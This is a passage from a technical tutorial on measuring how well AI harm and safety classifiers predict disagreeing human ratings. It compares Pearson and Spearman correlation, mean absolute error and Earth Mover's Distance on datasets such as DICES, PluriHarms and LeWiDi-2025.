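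A tester who ignores averaging can badly misjudge the difference between two studies' correlations. Xu and colleagues had language models rate the DICES conversations while playing annotators with particular demographic details, and the best of them had an r of 0.201, compared with GPT-4's 0.61. But the lower figure appears to be based on individual ratings, for which GPT-4's r would shrink to about 0.30 (0.61 × 0.49 / 0.99). In that case, averaging would explain most of the gap.

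### What the ceilings assume

Alpha matches the reliability of one rating only if it squares the distances between ratings, as the second version computed earlier for the invented items does. If alpha treats all disagreements alike, it can differ from that reliability. The difference should be small in DICES, because few annotators chose "unsure" and the two versions of alpha are identical when only two ratings are possible.

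The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that annotators are interchangeable, as *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Each additional annotator has to be as reliable as the others and agree with them as much as they agree with each other. Adding 20 careless annotators would raise reliability by less than the formula predicts.

Some people also tend to rate everything high or low, a tendency called severity. *PainterBench* (2026), which applies the formula to ratings of drawings, counts severity as error. That is right when different people rate different items, since an item could get a high average because its raters were strict. But every DICES annotator rated every conversation, so a strict annotator raises all the averages equally, which does not change r. The true ceiling for DICES averages is therefore probably a little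 above the unrounded figure of 0.987. This may explain why two of the measured correlations in the last table are slightly higher than expected.

The ceiling of 0.49 applies only to predictors that use no information about the annotator. If such information explained a third of the variance within items, the ceiling on correlation with individual ratings would rise to about 0.70. A model that uses it, like DEM-MoE, could in principle exceed 0.49.

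### A measured case: how safe a street feels

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that sorts street photographs into low, neutral and high risk. The researchers asked people to imagine standing at each location in Huddersfield, England, and to rate from 1 to 5 how safe they would feel. They collected 3,669 ratings of 494 images, an average of 7.4 per image.

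The classifier's r was 0.125 against single ratings and 0.262 against the image means. Its predictions were the same in both calculations, so the higher figure does not mean it judged streets better.

To estimate reliability, Parkinson and colleagues repeatedly split each image's raters into two random halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. The average correlation was 0.356, which the Spearman-Brown formula converts to a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of raters. Parkinson and colleagues estimate the reliability of a single rating at 0.138. Averaging should therefore multiply r by $\sqrt{0.525/0.138}$, or about 1.95, and it actually multiplied r by 2.1. An exact match was unlikely because the number of ratings per image varied widely. Sixteen images had about 64 ratings each, so they counted for much more in the calculation on single ratings.

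They give the ceiling for the image means as 0.737, although the square root of 0.525 is 0.725. With either value, the classifier's r was only about 36% of the ceiling, so disagreement between raters explains only part of its low score. Its r might be lower on a random sample of streets, because the researchers took equal numbers of images from each predicted class for most of their sample, while only about 5% of the locations in the city fell into the high-risk class.

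### Comparing classifiers and checking their order

Because r does not depend on the scale of the scores, it is useful for comparing classifiers that express harm in different units, such as a probability between 0 and 1 or a rating from 1 to 3. Movva and colleagues could compare language models' scores from 1 to 5 directly with the share of annotators who said "unsafe", without first deciding what share a score of 4 represented.

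The number of possible scores still affects r. Reducing the models' scores to "safe" or "unsafe" lowered r in all ten comparisons, in one case from 0.56 to 0.46. A fair comparison should give each classifier the same chance to produce intermediate scores.

A developer can also use r to check a classifier's ordering before choosing a cutoff. If more harmful items tend to get higher scores, the developer can use a sample of human ratings to set the cutoff. A simple rescaling can correct scores that are uniformly too high or too low, but it can't fix a poor ordering. In Lyu and Thompson's study, adjusting the judges' scores to match workers' ratings removed most of the average bias.

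However, r summarizes the whole range of items, while a cutoff depends on how the items near it are ordered. Parkinson and colleagues tested a second classifier on the same street images and got an r of 0.250, statistically indistinguishable from the first one's 0.262. Yet the two classifiers' predictions correlated with each other at only 0.155. The first mainly separated low-risk streets from the rest, and the second mainly separated high-risk ones. A developer who wanted to steer people away from the worst streets would have reason to prefer the second, despite its slightly lower r.

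Spearman's rank correlation, a common alternative, replaces each value with its rank and calculates r on the ranks. Tied values share their average rank. For the worked example at the start of this section, Spearman's correlation is 0.83, close to Pearson's 0.87.

The two measures differ more when the relationship is curved. Suppose five items have human means of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.99. Both put the items in the same order, so Spearman's correlation is 1, but Pearson's is 0.85 because the points do not lie on a straight line. For any cutoff on the human scale, some cutoff on the classifier's scale splits the items the same way, so Spearman's correlation is the better guide to whether a cutoff can work. In the street study, where the classifier had only three possible outputs, the two measures gave almost the same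 results. Spearman's correlation was 0.122 on single ratings and 0.258 on image means.

Ranks don't show how far apart items are, though. Swapping two neighbouring items lowers Spearman's correlation by the same amount whether their human means differ by 0.01 or by a full point. When many harmless items have nearly equal means, chance differences between annotators can determine much of the ranking, and a classifier that doesn't reproduce them gets a lower Spearman's correlation. Pearson's correlation gives such small differences little weight.

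## Mean absolute error: how far predictions lie from ratings

Pearson correlation does not show whether a classifier's scores are too high or too low. MAE, the average gap between prediction and rating, is sensitive to this. For $N$ predictions $x_i$ and ratings $y_i$,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|x_i-y_i|$$

The original, timid and harsh classifiers in the last section all had an r of 0.87, but their gaps from the human means are quite different.

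| Item | Original | Timid | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MAE | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

MAE does not include the direction of each gap, so it cannot distinguish the timid classifier from the harsh one. The average signed gap can, because it is -0.5 for the timid classifier and +0.5 for the harsh one.

### Item-level and individual-level MAE

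When several people rate each item, a tester can average before or after measuring the gaps. Let $x_{ij}$ be the prediction for annotator $j$ on item $i$, and $y_{ij}$ the rating that person gave. With $I$ items and $n$ annotators per item,

$$\text{item-level MAE} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i |\bar{x}_i-\bar{y}_i| \qquad \text{individual-level MAE} = \frac{1}{In}\sum_i\sum_j |x_{ij}-y_{ij}|$$

A classifier that predicts the mean rating of each invented item has an item-level MAE of 0. Its individual-level MAE is 0.25, all of which comes from item 2, where a prediction of 2 is one point away from every rating. If annotators disagree about an item, a classifier that gives each item a single score cannot reach an individual-level MAE of 0.

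Xu and colleagues took their individual-level MAE from earlier research on toxic comments. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, argued that standard tests overstate how well models perform, and compared predictions with each annotator's stable opinions instead. On one toxicity task, this lowered the model's ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one.

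A year later, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) reported individual-level MAE for a model that predicts how each annotator would rate a comment. A developer chooses the make-up of a "jury", such as six conservatives and six liberals, and the comment's score is the average of the jurors' predicted ratings. The researchers used the ratings collected for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, which run from 0 to 4. They tested three models on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 new comments.

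| Information the model used | Individual-level MAE |
|---|---|
| Text only, one score per comment | 0.90 |
| Text and the annotator's demographic groups | 0.81 |
| Text, groups and the annotator's identity | 0.61 |

Group membership accounted for 0.09 of the improvement and each rater's identity for another 0.20, so most of the gain came from learning individual raters' habits.

The same model had a much lower MAE on averages. For 550 comments with ten annotators each, the average of its ten predictions differed from the average of the ten ratings by 0.27. If the ten errors were independent, averaging them would divide their typical size by about 3.2, reducing 0.61 to 0.19. The actual figure is higher, probably because the model sometimes misjudged a comment in the same way for all ten annotators. Much of the drop from 0.61 to 0.27 comes from disagreement that cancels out in the average.

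### Why the best single guess is the median

The best single prediction under MAE is the median, the middle rating when all the ratings are in order, whereas under squared error it is the mean. If a guess is below the median, raising it slightly brings it closer to at least half of the ratings and further from the rest, so the average gap cannot grow. Lowering a guess that is above the median has the same effect.

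Suppose 61% of the ratings in DICES are 1, 6% are 2 and 33% are 3, in line with the shares Aroyo and colleagues found. A classifier that gives the same answer for every conversation and every annotator would have the following MAE.

| Constant prediction | Individual-level MAE |
|---|---|
| 1 (the median) | 0.72 |
| 1.72 (the mean) | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1.28 |

A classifier that labels every reply harmless therefore has a lower MAE than one that always predicts the mean, although it never detects a harmful reply.

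A classifier can also lower its MAE on a single text by predicting the majority's rating for everyone. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rate a text 1 and 40% rate it 3. Predicting 1 for everyone gives an MAE of 0.8, while predicting the mean of 1.8 gives 0.96. A third classifier could draw each person's rating at random, with a 60% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 3. In a large group it would reproduce the split almost perfectly, but its MAE would also be 0.96 because it would often predict the wrong rating for an individual. The first classifier gets the best score even though it never predicts the minority's rating, and the other two tie even though only the third preserves the disagreement.

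If most ratings lie in the middle of the scale, the median is instead a safe middle answer. On an evenly divided text like item 2, every constant guess from 1 to 3 has the same MAE of 1.

Predicting for each annotator reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the earlier example of strict and lenient annotators, 80% of each type gave their typical rating. Predictions of 2.6 and 1.4 minimise squared error and have an MAE of 0.64. Predictions of 3 and 1 lower the MAE to 0.40. They also restore the full spread of ratings, but only by treating all strict annotators as if they agreed. If 70% of strict annotators and 90% of lenient ones rate a text 1, predicting 1 for everybody minimises MAE, and the predictions show none of the disagreement.

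Xu and colleagues and *Jury Learning* trained their models to minimize squared error but evaluated them by MAE. Moving such a model's predictions from 2.6 to 3 and from 1.4 to 1 would improve its MAE without giving it any new information about the annotators. A small difference in MAE between two models may therefore reflect their training objectives more than what they learned about the annotators.

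### Scale width and constant baselines

Xu and colleagues had four language models play annotators with given demographic details, without training them on those people's ratings. The texts were offensive comments, toxic comments, emails rated for politeness, conversations between doctors and patients, and the DICES conversations, which Xu and colleagues call Safety.

They compared the models with two baselines, one that guessed at random and one that always predicted the data set's mean rating. LLaMA-3.3-70B was the best model on every data set except patient-centered communication.

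| Data set | Random guess | Mean guess | LLaMA-3.3-70B | LLaMA's MAE divided by scale width | LLaMA's MAE compared with mean guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.954 | 0.815 | 0.778 | 0.195 | 5% lower |
| Politeness | 1.127 | 0.846 | 0.933 | 0.233 | 10% higher |
| Safety | 0.851 | 0.829 | 0.488 | 0.244 | 41% lower |
| Patient-centered communication | 1.233 | 0.873 | 1.015 | 0.254 | 16% higher |
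| Toxicity | 1.311 | 1.045 | 0.927 | 0.232 | 11% lower |

Safety has the lowest raw error of the five, but Xu and colleagues point out that this reflects its narrower scale, which runs from 1 to 3 while the others run from 1 to 5. A one-point error is half the length of the Safety scale but only a quarter of the others. When each error is divided by the width of its scale, Safety has the second-highest error.

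Adjusting for scale width is not enough, however, because it ignores where people's ratings lie. DICES annotators mostly chose the two ends of the scale, so a constant guess near the middle is far from nearly all of their ratings. Always guessing the mean rating gives an error of 41% of the scale on Safety but only 20% on Offensiveness. Compared with this baseline, LLaMA did far better on Safety than on anything else. Comparing errors with a constant baseline is more useful than adjusting for scale width because the baseline shows how hard the ratings are to predict.

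The Safety result also calls for some caution. A smaller LLaMA model that Xu and colleagues trained on DICES ratings had an MAE of about 0.63, so 0.488 is surprisingly low for a model without that training. Given how often annotators chose each rating, an MAE of 0.488 on individual ratings would imply an r of at least about 0.3, but the best prompted model had an r of only 0.201. Xu and colleagues may have calculated MAE and r on different ratings or at different levels of averaging. If so, the comparison with the mean guess could be misleading.

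The results elsewhere are weak. Of the 20 combinations of model and data set, 16 had a higher MAE than the mean guess, which repeats a single number for every text and every person, and seven had a higher MAE than random guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models approximate human ratings moderately well, but all four models had a higher MAE than the mean guess on Politeness and patient-centered communication.

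That does not make the mean guess a better model of people, since it has no variation and cannot rank two texts. The instructions may also have put the language models at a disadvantage. For patient-centered communication, Xu and colleagues told the models to use the whole scale from 1 to 5 over many ratings. On that data set and the three others with five-point scales, they encouraged the models to choose 1 or 5 when the text strongly supported it. Such instructions can make ratings more varied, and variation raises MAE when it does not match the right person and text.

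### PluriHarms: predictions fitted to one person

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement about prompts that users might send to a chatbot. A language model rewrote thousands of existing prompts at eleven levels of harm, and the researchers selected 150 of the rewritten prompts, aiming to take 64% from the three middle levels. A hundred people in the United States rated all 150 from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximally harmful).

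The researchers fitted the models on 100 prompts and tested them on the other 50. They fitted some methods twice, once to each person's ratings and once to the average ratings of all 100 people. In both cases they measured how far the predictions were from each person's own ratings on the test prompts, then averaged over people, so the two columns below are comparable. The errors are fractions of the scale, so 0.20 means 20 points out of 100.

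| Method | Fitted to each person | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | – | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of values | 0.233 | 0.260 |
| GPT-4.1 with rated examples | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| GPT-5 with rated examples | 0.195 | 0.256 |
| SafetyAnalyst | 0.311 | 0.361 |
| WildGuard, probabilities | – | 0.364 |
| WildGuard, labels | – | 0.403 |
| Random guesses | – | 0.386 |

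Li and colleagues chose MAE partly because it does not disproportionately penalize confident predictions. Squared error would count one gap of 80 points as heavily as 16 gaps of 20 points.

GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.263 with no examples, 0.254 with examples showing average ratings, and 0.196 with examples showing the person's own ratings. Switching from average to personal ratings therefore reduced the error by about six points on the 100-point scale. All 13 language models tested with both kinds of examples did better with the person's own ratings. Some of these scores may cover only part of the test, though. Qwen3 8B had an MAE of 0.197 but completed only 65.6% of its predictions.

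The summary of values worked less well than the examples. GPT-4.1 read a person's ratings, wrote a list of values that might explain them, and used the list to predict new ratings. This gave an MAE of 0.233, so the list seems to have lost information from the ratings.

Personalization also helped SafetyAnalyst, a specialized safety model introduced in *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). The model lists the possible harms and benefits of answering a prompt and combines them into a score, using 28 adjustable weights for things such as the type of harm and its likelihood. Refitting the weights to each person lowered the error from 0.361 to 0.311, which was still higher than GPT-4.1's error without any examples.

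The labels from WildGuard, a classifier that marks prompts as safe or harmful, had a higher error than random guessing. A label can only be 0 or 1, the two ends of the scale, so it is always half the scale away from a rating of 50. WildGuard's probabilities did better because they can take intermediate values. But they measure how likely a prompt is to be harmful, not how harmful it is. A classifier may give a slightly harmful prompt a 95% probability of harm, and the MAE would be large if people rated that prompt 30. Pearson correlation would be a fairer test of whether WildGuard puts the prompts in the right order.

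The study has no constant baseline, but the random one gives an idea of how a constant would perform. If the random guesses were uniform between 0 and 1, their expected distance from a rating $y$ is

$$\frac{1}{4}+\left(y-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

An average error of 0.386 then implies that the ratings had an average squared distance of 0.136 from the midpoint. A classifier that always answered 50 out of 100 would therefore have an MAE between 0.27 and 0.37. WildGuard's MAE of 0.364 is near the top of that range, so WildGuard may have done no better than always answering 50. GPT-4.1 did better than that even without examples, though perhaps only slightly.

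A more demanding baseline for the personalized models would be each person's own median rating, because some people rate everything harshly and a model could lower its error by learning only that. With 10 or 20 personal examples, choosing those most similar to the test prompt worked better than choosing at random, which suggests that the models also learned people's views of particular subjects. This advantage disappeared with 50 examples. Without the baseline of personal medians, it is hard to know how much of the six-point gain came from such views and how much from general harshness.

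### Low individual error with the wrong spread

A lower individual-level MAE does not guarantee that predictions vary as much as people's ratings do. Suppose half of the annotators rate a prompt 20 and half rate it 80. Personalized predictions of 40 and 60 have an MAE of 20 points, about the same as GPT-4.1's, and so do predictions of 0 and 100. But the standard deviation is 30 for the ratings, 10 for predictions of 40 and 60, and 50 for predictions of 0 and 100. PluriHarms shows that personalization brings predictions closer to individuals' ratings, but it reports no measure of spread that could distinguish these cases.

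Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, measured the spread of predictions in addition to the usual errors. They used the same toxicity ratings as *Jury Learning* and gave their model written descriptions of each annotator's demographic details and answers to a survey about online content. For each comment, they calculated the variance of the predictions and the variance of the human ratings, then averaged the gap between the two across comments.

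| Information the model used | Individual-level MAE | Item-level MAE | Error in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Text and annotator ID | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| Text and demographics | 0.79 | 0.44 | 1.01 |
| Text, demographics and survey | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The text-only model gives every annotator of a comment the same prediction, so its predicted variance is zero. Its error of 1.16 should therefore equal the average variance of the human ratings. The best model's error is 33% lower than the error from assuming that everyone agrees, but its estimates of disagreement are still off by 0.78 on average.

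Adding annotator IDs slightly increased individual-level MAE and slightly reduced the error in variance. A tester who looked only at MAE would reject the model that predicted variance more accurately. The differences may be due to chance, but they show that the two measures can rank models differently.

The error also depends on how a model is designed to use annotator IDs. With demographics and IDs, the model of Fleisig and colleagues had an individual-level MAE of 0.80 in a version matched to the earlier study, compared with 0.61 for *Jury Learning*. *Jury Learning* has a learned embedding for each annotator, while Fleisig and colleagues gave their language model the ID as text, and an arbitrary number gives such a model little information.

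### Averages by demographic group

Researchers often calculate MAE separately for each demographic group to check whether a model predicts some groups' ratings less accurately than others'. In *Jury Learning*, the model that gave one score per comment showed clear differences in MAE between groups.

| Annotators | One score per comment | Individual predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
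| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

On average, 74% of a comment's annotators were White, so a model that predicts the average rating would mostly reflect their views. Its error was 35% higher for Black annotators than for Asian annotators. Predicting each annotator's rating separately reduced this difference to about 5%.

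A group's MAE can be high because the model misjudges the group's average opinion or because the group's members disagree with one another. Suppose one group rates a text 1, 1, 3 and 3, another rates it 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the model predicts 2 for everybody. The model is right about both averages, but its MAE is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. To tell the two causes apart, a tester also needs the item-level error within each group.

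Fleisig and colleagues did this for annotators who belonged to the group that a comment targeted. Compared with the text-only baseline, their best model reduced the error for these annotators' individual ratings from 0.89 to 0.73 and for their average rating from 0.76 to 0.59. The error in the variance of their ratings fell from 1.69 to 1.22, which still leaves much of the disagreement within these groups unexplained.

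The reported MAE also depends on how researchers combine group results. If 90 annotators have an MAE of 0.5 and 10 have an MAE of 0.9, the overall MAE is 0.54, but the average of the two groups' MAEs is 0.7. Xu and colleagues seem to give groups equal weight. On Offensiveness, their fine-tuned LLaMA had an average MAE of 0.757 across age groups and 0.565 across racial groups. These figures would have been nearly equal if each group had counted in proportion to its number of ratings. With equal weights, poor results for a small group affect the average as much as results for a large one, but a few annotators can also have a large effect on it.

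A model can lower a group's MAE without learning anything about the group. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) tested language models on five annotation tasks and found that training improved their predictions mainly because they learned the habits of particular annotators, while learning little about how demographic details relate to ratings. A low MAE for Black annotators may therefore mean that a model has learned how certain Black annotators rate, which would be little help in predicting the ratings of other Black annotators.

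## Earth Mover's Distance: whether the spread of ratings is reproduced

If 60% of annotators rate a text 1 and 40% rate it 3, a classifier that predicts the mean for everyone has the same MAE (0.96) as one that reproduces the split by drawing ratings at random. With many annotators, the EMD is 0.96 for the first classifier and close to 0 for the second, because EMD compares the predicted and actual ratings as a whole rather than person by person.

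### Moving ratings along the scale

EMD treats each distribution as a pile of earth spread along the rating scale. Turning the predicted pile into the human one takes work, equal to the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels, and EMD is the least work that will do the job. If $q_k$ is the predicted share of rating $k$, $p_l$ is the human share of rating $l$, and $f_{kl}$ is the share moved from $k$ to $l$, then

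$$\text{EMD} = \min_f \sum_k\sum_l f_{kl}\,|k-l| \qquad \text{where } \sum_l f_{kl}=q_k,\ \sum_k f_{kl}=p_l,\ f_{kl}\ge 0$$

On a single scale nobody has to search for the best plan. Consider the boundary between ratings 1 and 2. If 50% of the human ratings lie below it but none of the predicted ones do, half of the earth has to cross it, whatever else happens. Adding up these crossings over all the boundaries gives the total work:

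$$\text{EMD} = \Delta \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |F_{\text{human}}(k) - F_{\text{pred}}(k)|$$

Here $F(k)$ is the cumulative share of ratings at or below $k$, $K$ is the number of points on the scale, and $\Delta$ is the step between adjacent points, which is 1 on the DICES scale. The calculation below is for item 2, which annotators rated 1, 1, 3 and 3, with a prediction of 2 for every annotator.

| Rating | Human share at or below | Predicted share at or below | Gap |
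|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The EMD is 1 because half of the predicted 2s have to move down one point and the other half up one point.

The formula also works when the human data is a single rating. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses it to score predictions for annotators who disagreed with the majority. If a model predicts a 70% chance that such an annotator will choose 1, a 10% chance of 2 and a 20% chance of 3, and the annotator chooses 3, the EMD is 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5.

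When both sides have the same number of ratings, there is an even simpler method. Sort the predictions, sort the ratings, pair them off in order and average the gaps. EMD is therefore the MAE that a model would have if its predictions for an item could be handed to whichever annotators they suited best. It can't exceed the individual-level MAE on that item, and it can't be smaller than the gap between the two means. Averaged over items,

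$$\text{item-level MAE} \le \text{per-item EMD} \le \text{individual-level MAE}$$

In the earlier example of strict and lenient annotators, where the predictions are 2.6 and 1.4 and the ratings are split evenly between 3 and 1, the three values are 0, 0.4 and 0.64. If a classifier gives all annotators of an item the same score, reassigning its predictions among them changes nothing, so its per-item EMD equals its individual-level MAE.

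### Measures that ignore the order of ratings

Several other measures compare distributions without using distances along the scale. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the two shares of each rating, $\sum_k |p_k-q_k|$. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance compare the shares through logarithms:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k} \qquad \text{JS}(p,q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}$$

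where $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$. KL divergence changes if the two distributions swap places, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a rating that somebody gave. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which collected 100 annotations for each example, chose Jensen-Shannon distance as its main measure because it is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1.

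Suppose that everyone rates an item 1. With logarithms to base 2, the measures give the following values.

| Prediction | Manhattan | KL | Jensen-Shannon | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2s | 2 | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| All 3s | 2 | infinite | 1 | 2 |
| Half 1s, half 2s | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Half 1s, half 3s | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 1 |

When everyone finds an item harmless, EMD is the only one of the four measures that scores a prediction of "everyone is unsure" as better than "everyone finds this harmful". EMD also scores "all 2s" and "half 1s, half 3s" as equally wrong, while the other three measures score the second as better because half of its ratings are exactly right.

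EMD is not yet a standard choice. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, and its review of evaluation measures lists only two distances between distributions, KL and Jensen-Shannon.

### When order should not count

Measures that ignore order are better when the labels have no order. In natural language inference, for example, annotators label whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and a distance between these labels would be arbitrary.

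With only two labels, EMD and Manhattan distance rank models identically, because the Manhattan distance is always double the EMD. If 60% of people say "harmful" and a model predicts 50%, the EMD is 0.1 and the Manhattan distance is 0.2. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) used Manhattan distance on four sets of yes-or-no labels for abuse, misogyny, hate speech and offensiveness, so EMD would have ranked models the same way. However, the abuse labels were originally on a five-point scale, which the paper reduced to two labels, following earlier work. That step removed any information about degrees of abuse, so neither measure could capture it.

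DICES lies somewhere in between, since placing "unsure" at the midpoint is a choice. Nobody was unsure about item 2, so a prediction that everyone is unsure has a Manhattan distance of 2, the largest possible. Its EMD is 1, half the maximum. A prediction of all 1s has the same EMD, although it matches half of the annotators. If "unsure" means "I can't tell" and not "moderately harmful", Manhattan distance better describes the error in predicting "unsure". A tester who doesn't know which meaning annotators had in mind can report both distances.

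### One item at a time, or all items together

A tester can compute EMD for each item and average the results (per-item EMD), or put the ratings of all items into one distribution and compute EMD once (pooled EMD). Pooling discards the information about which ratings belong to which text. Suppose a classifier predicts the following distributions for the four invented items.

| Item | Human ratings | Predictions | EMD |
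|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |

Every item is wrong, and the per-item EMD is 1.5. The item means are in exactly the opposite order to the human means, so r is -1. But both sets of ratings contain six 1s, four 2s and six 3s in total, so the pooled EMD is 0.

Pooled EMD can also miss a complete loss of disagreement, because it doesn't distinguish differences between texts from differences between annotators. For example, annotators might split evenly between 1 and 3 on each of two texts, while a classifier predicts all 1s for one text and all 3s for the other. The classifier shows no disagreement about either text, but its pooled predictions are half 1s and half 3s, like the human ratings, so pooled EMD is 0. The per-item EMD is 1 for each text.

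If every item has the same number of ratings, pooled EMD cannot exceed per-item EMD. A low pooled value shows that the classifier uses each part of the scale about as often as people do, which helps a developer estimate how much traffic people would find harmful. However, a low pooled value is weak evidence that the classifier preserves disagreement.

Xu and colleagues write that their EMD compares "predicted and true distributions of annotator ratings", which could mean they computed it per item or on ratings pooled across items. The code link in their preprint is a placeholder, so readers can't check the code to find out which. They report a notable improvement in EMD for DEM-MoE on Offensiveness and patient-centered communication. If they computed EMD per item, the model came closer to the actual split of opinion on each text, but if they pooled the ratings, it may only have learned how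 often people use each rating.

The choice between per-item and pooled EMD matters most for a model like ModernBERT, which gives one score per item. Per-item EMD counts all the disagreement that a single score leaves out. In a pooled comparison, the model's scores for different texts form a distribution that can look diverse, even though each text has only one score. There is a practical reason to pool when items have few ratings, as in patient-centered communication, which averages only 3.33 per item. DICES has 123 per item, so pooling is unnecessary there.

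### Decimal predictions and whole-number ratings

Annotators give whole numbers, while DEM-MoE and many similar models output decimals such as 1.4. EMD can compare the two directly, because the distance from 1.4 to 1 is 0.4. Manhattan distance and the logarithmic measures treat 1.4 and 1 as unrelated categories, so a tester has to round the predictions or sort them into bins first.

Rounding can raise or lower EMD. In the earlier example, the strict and lenient annotators split evenly between ratings of 1 and 3, and the predictions depended on how reliably each type gave its typical rating.

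| Share giving the typical rating | Predictions | EMD | EMD after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 and 2.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.4 and 2.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

In the 80% row, rounding hides a loss of spread. It also removes small errors from the score on texts that people agree about. If everyone rates a text 1 and the model predicts 1.2 for everyone, rounding reduces the EMD from 0.2 to 0.

Unrounded predictions are therefore the better basis for judging a model. Rounded ones are appropriate if the deployed system will output whole ratings. The tester should round either every model's predictions or none, since a model that already outputs whole numbers gains nothing from rounding.

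A tester also has to check the units of a model's outputs. Xu and colleagues trained DEM-MoE on standardized ratings, which they computed by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The tester has to convert such a model's outputs back to the original scale, or the EMD will be in standard deviations instead of rating points.

### LeWiDi-2025

In 2025, the LeWiDi competition, which asked teams to predict distributions as well as individual ratings, switched from scoring distributions by cross-entropy to using EMD, which it calls Wasserstein distance. Leonardelli and colleagues, who organized the 2025 round, cite a 2024 study by Rizzi and others which found that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively and that Manhattan distance suits yes-or-no labels better. A perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0 on a unanimous text but 0.69 on an evenly divided one, so a model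 scores worse when annotators disagree, even if it predicts their disagreement exactly. EMD and Manhattan distance are 0 in both cases.

The organizers kept Manhattan distance for irony (yes or no) and for natural language inference. They used EMD for the two data sets with ordered scales, so that predicting a nearby rating would count as a smaller error than predicting a distant one. Annotators rated sarcasm from 1 to 6 in one data set, and in the other, paraphrase, they rated how similar two questions were in meaning from -5 to 5. The organizers computed EMD for each item and averaged the results.

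| System | Sarcasm | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 1.200 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 1.120 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 1.605 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.983 |
| Most frequent training distribution | 1.170 | 3.231 |
| Random predictions | 1.543 | 3.350 |

Differences between the top systems were small. In the organizers' significance tests, Opt-ICL and DeMeVa did not differ significantly on sarcasm, and neither did Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter on paraphrase.

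Raw EMD is higher on paraphrase than on sarcasm because the paraphrase scale is twice as wide. The best EMD divided by scale width is 0.149 on sarcasm and 0.098 on paraphrase. The best system cut EMD by 36% on sarcasm and by 70% on paraphrase compared with the most-frequent baseline. The organizers list EMD's dependence on the data set as a limitation. Dividing by the width sets the upper limit at 1 but, as with MAE, doesn't adjust for where people's ratings lie.

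Paraphrase was also an unusually favourable test, because the same four annotators rated all 500 question pairs and explained their ratings in writing, and all three leading teams gave those explanations to their models.

Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter, the top three overall, predicted each annotator's rating and built the distributions from those predictions. Opt-ICL is a language model first trained on more than 40 data sets rich in disagreement. For each prediction, its prompt included as many of that annotator's past ratings as would fit. Including these ratings improved performance greatly, while demographic details made a negligible difference. Predicting individual ratings seems to be a good way to predict the distribution, at least when earlier ratings from the same annotators are available, as they were for all annotators here.

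The competition also shows that EMD can distinguish systems with similar errors on individual ratings. On sarcasm, twinhter and a team called BoN Appetite had errors of 22.8% and 23.1% of the scale, and the organizers ranked them equal. Their EMDs differed significantly, at 0.835 and 0.928.

### Hedged predictions and the variance of ratings

A model can get a fairly low EMD on disputed texts without distinguishing them from undisputed ones. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which analyses yes-or-no votes on tweets, describes this problem for Manhattan distance. A model that predicts about 0.5 for every tweet scores well on the disputed ones because their votes also average close to 0.5. EMD has the same weakness, since the two measures are equivalent for yes-or-no votes. The study therefore adds a rank correlation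 between the model's uncertainty about each tweet and the annotators' disagreement about it. A model that always predicts about 0.5 cannot do well on this measure.

Zhang and Çöltekin ran a similar test for graded ratings by correlating predicted variance with human variance. They also varied the training loss, so their work also tests EMD as a loss. All the models had the same architecture and text embeddings. One predicted the variance directly, and another, trained with binary cross-entropy, predicted only the share of ratings above the midpoint. The rest predicted the whole distribution.

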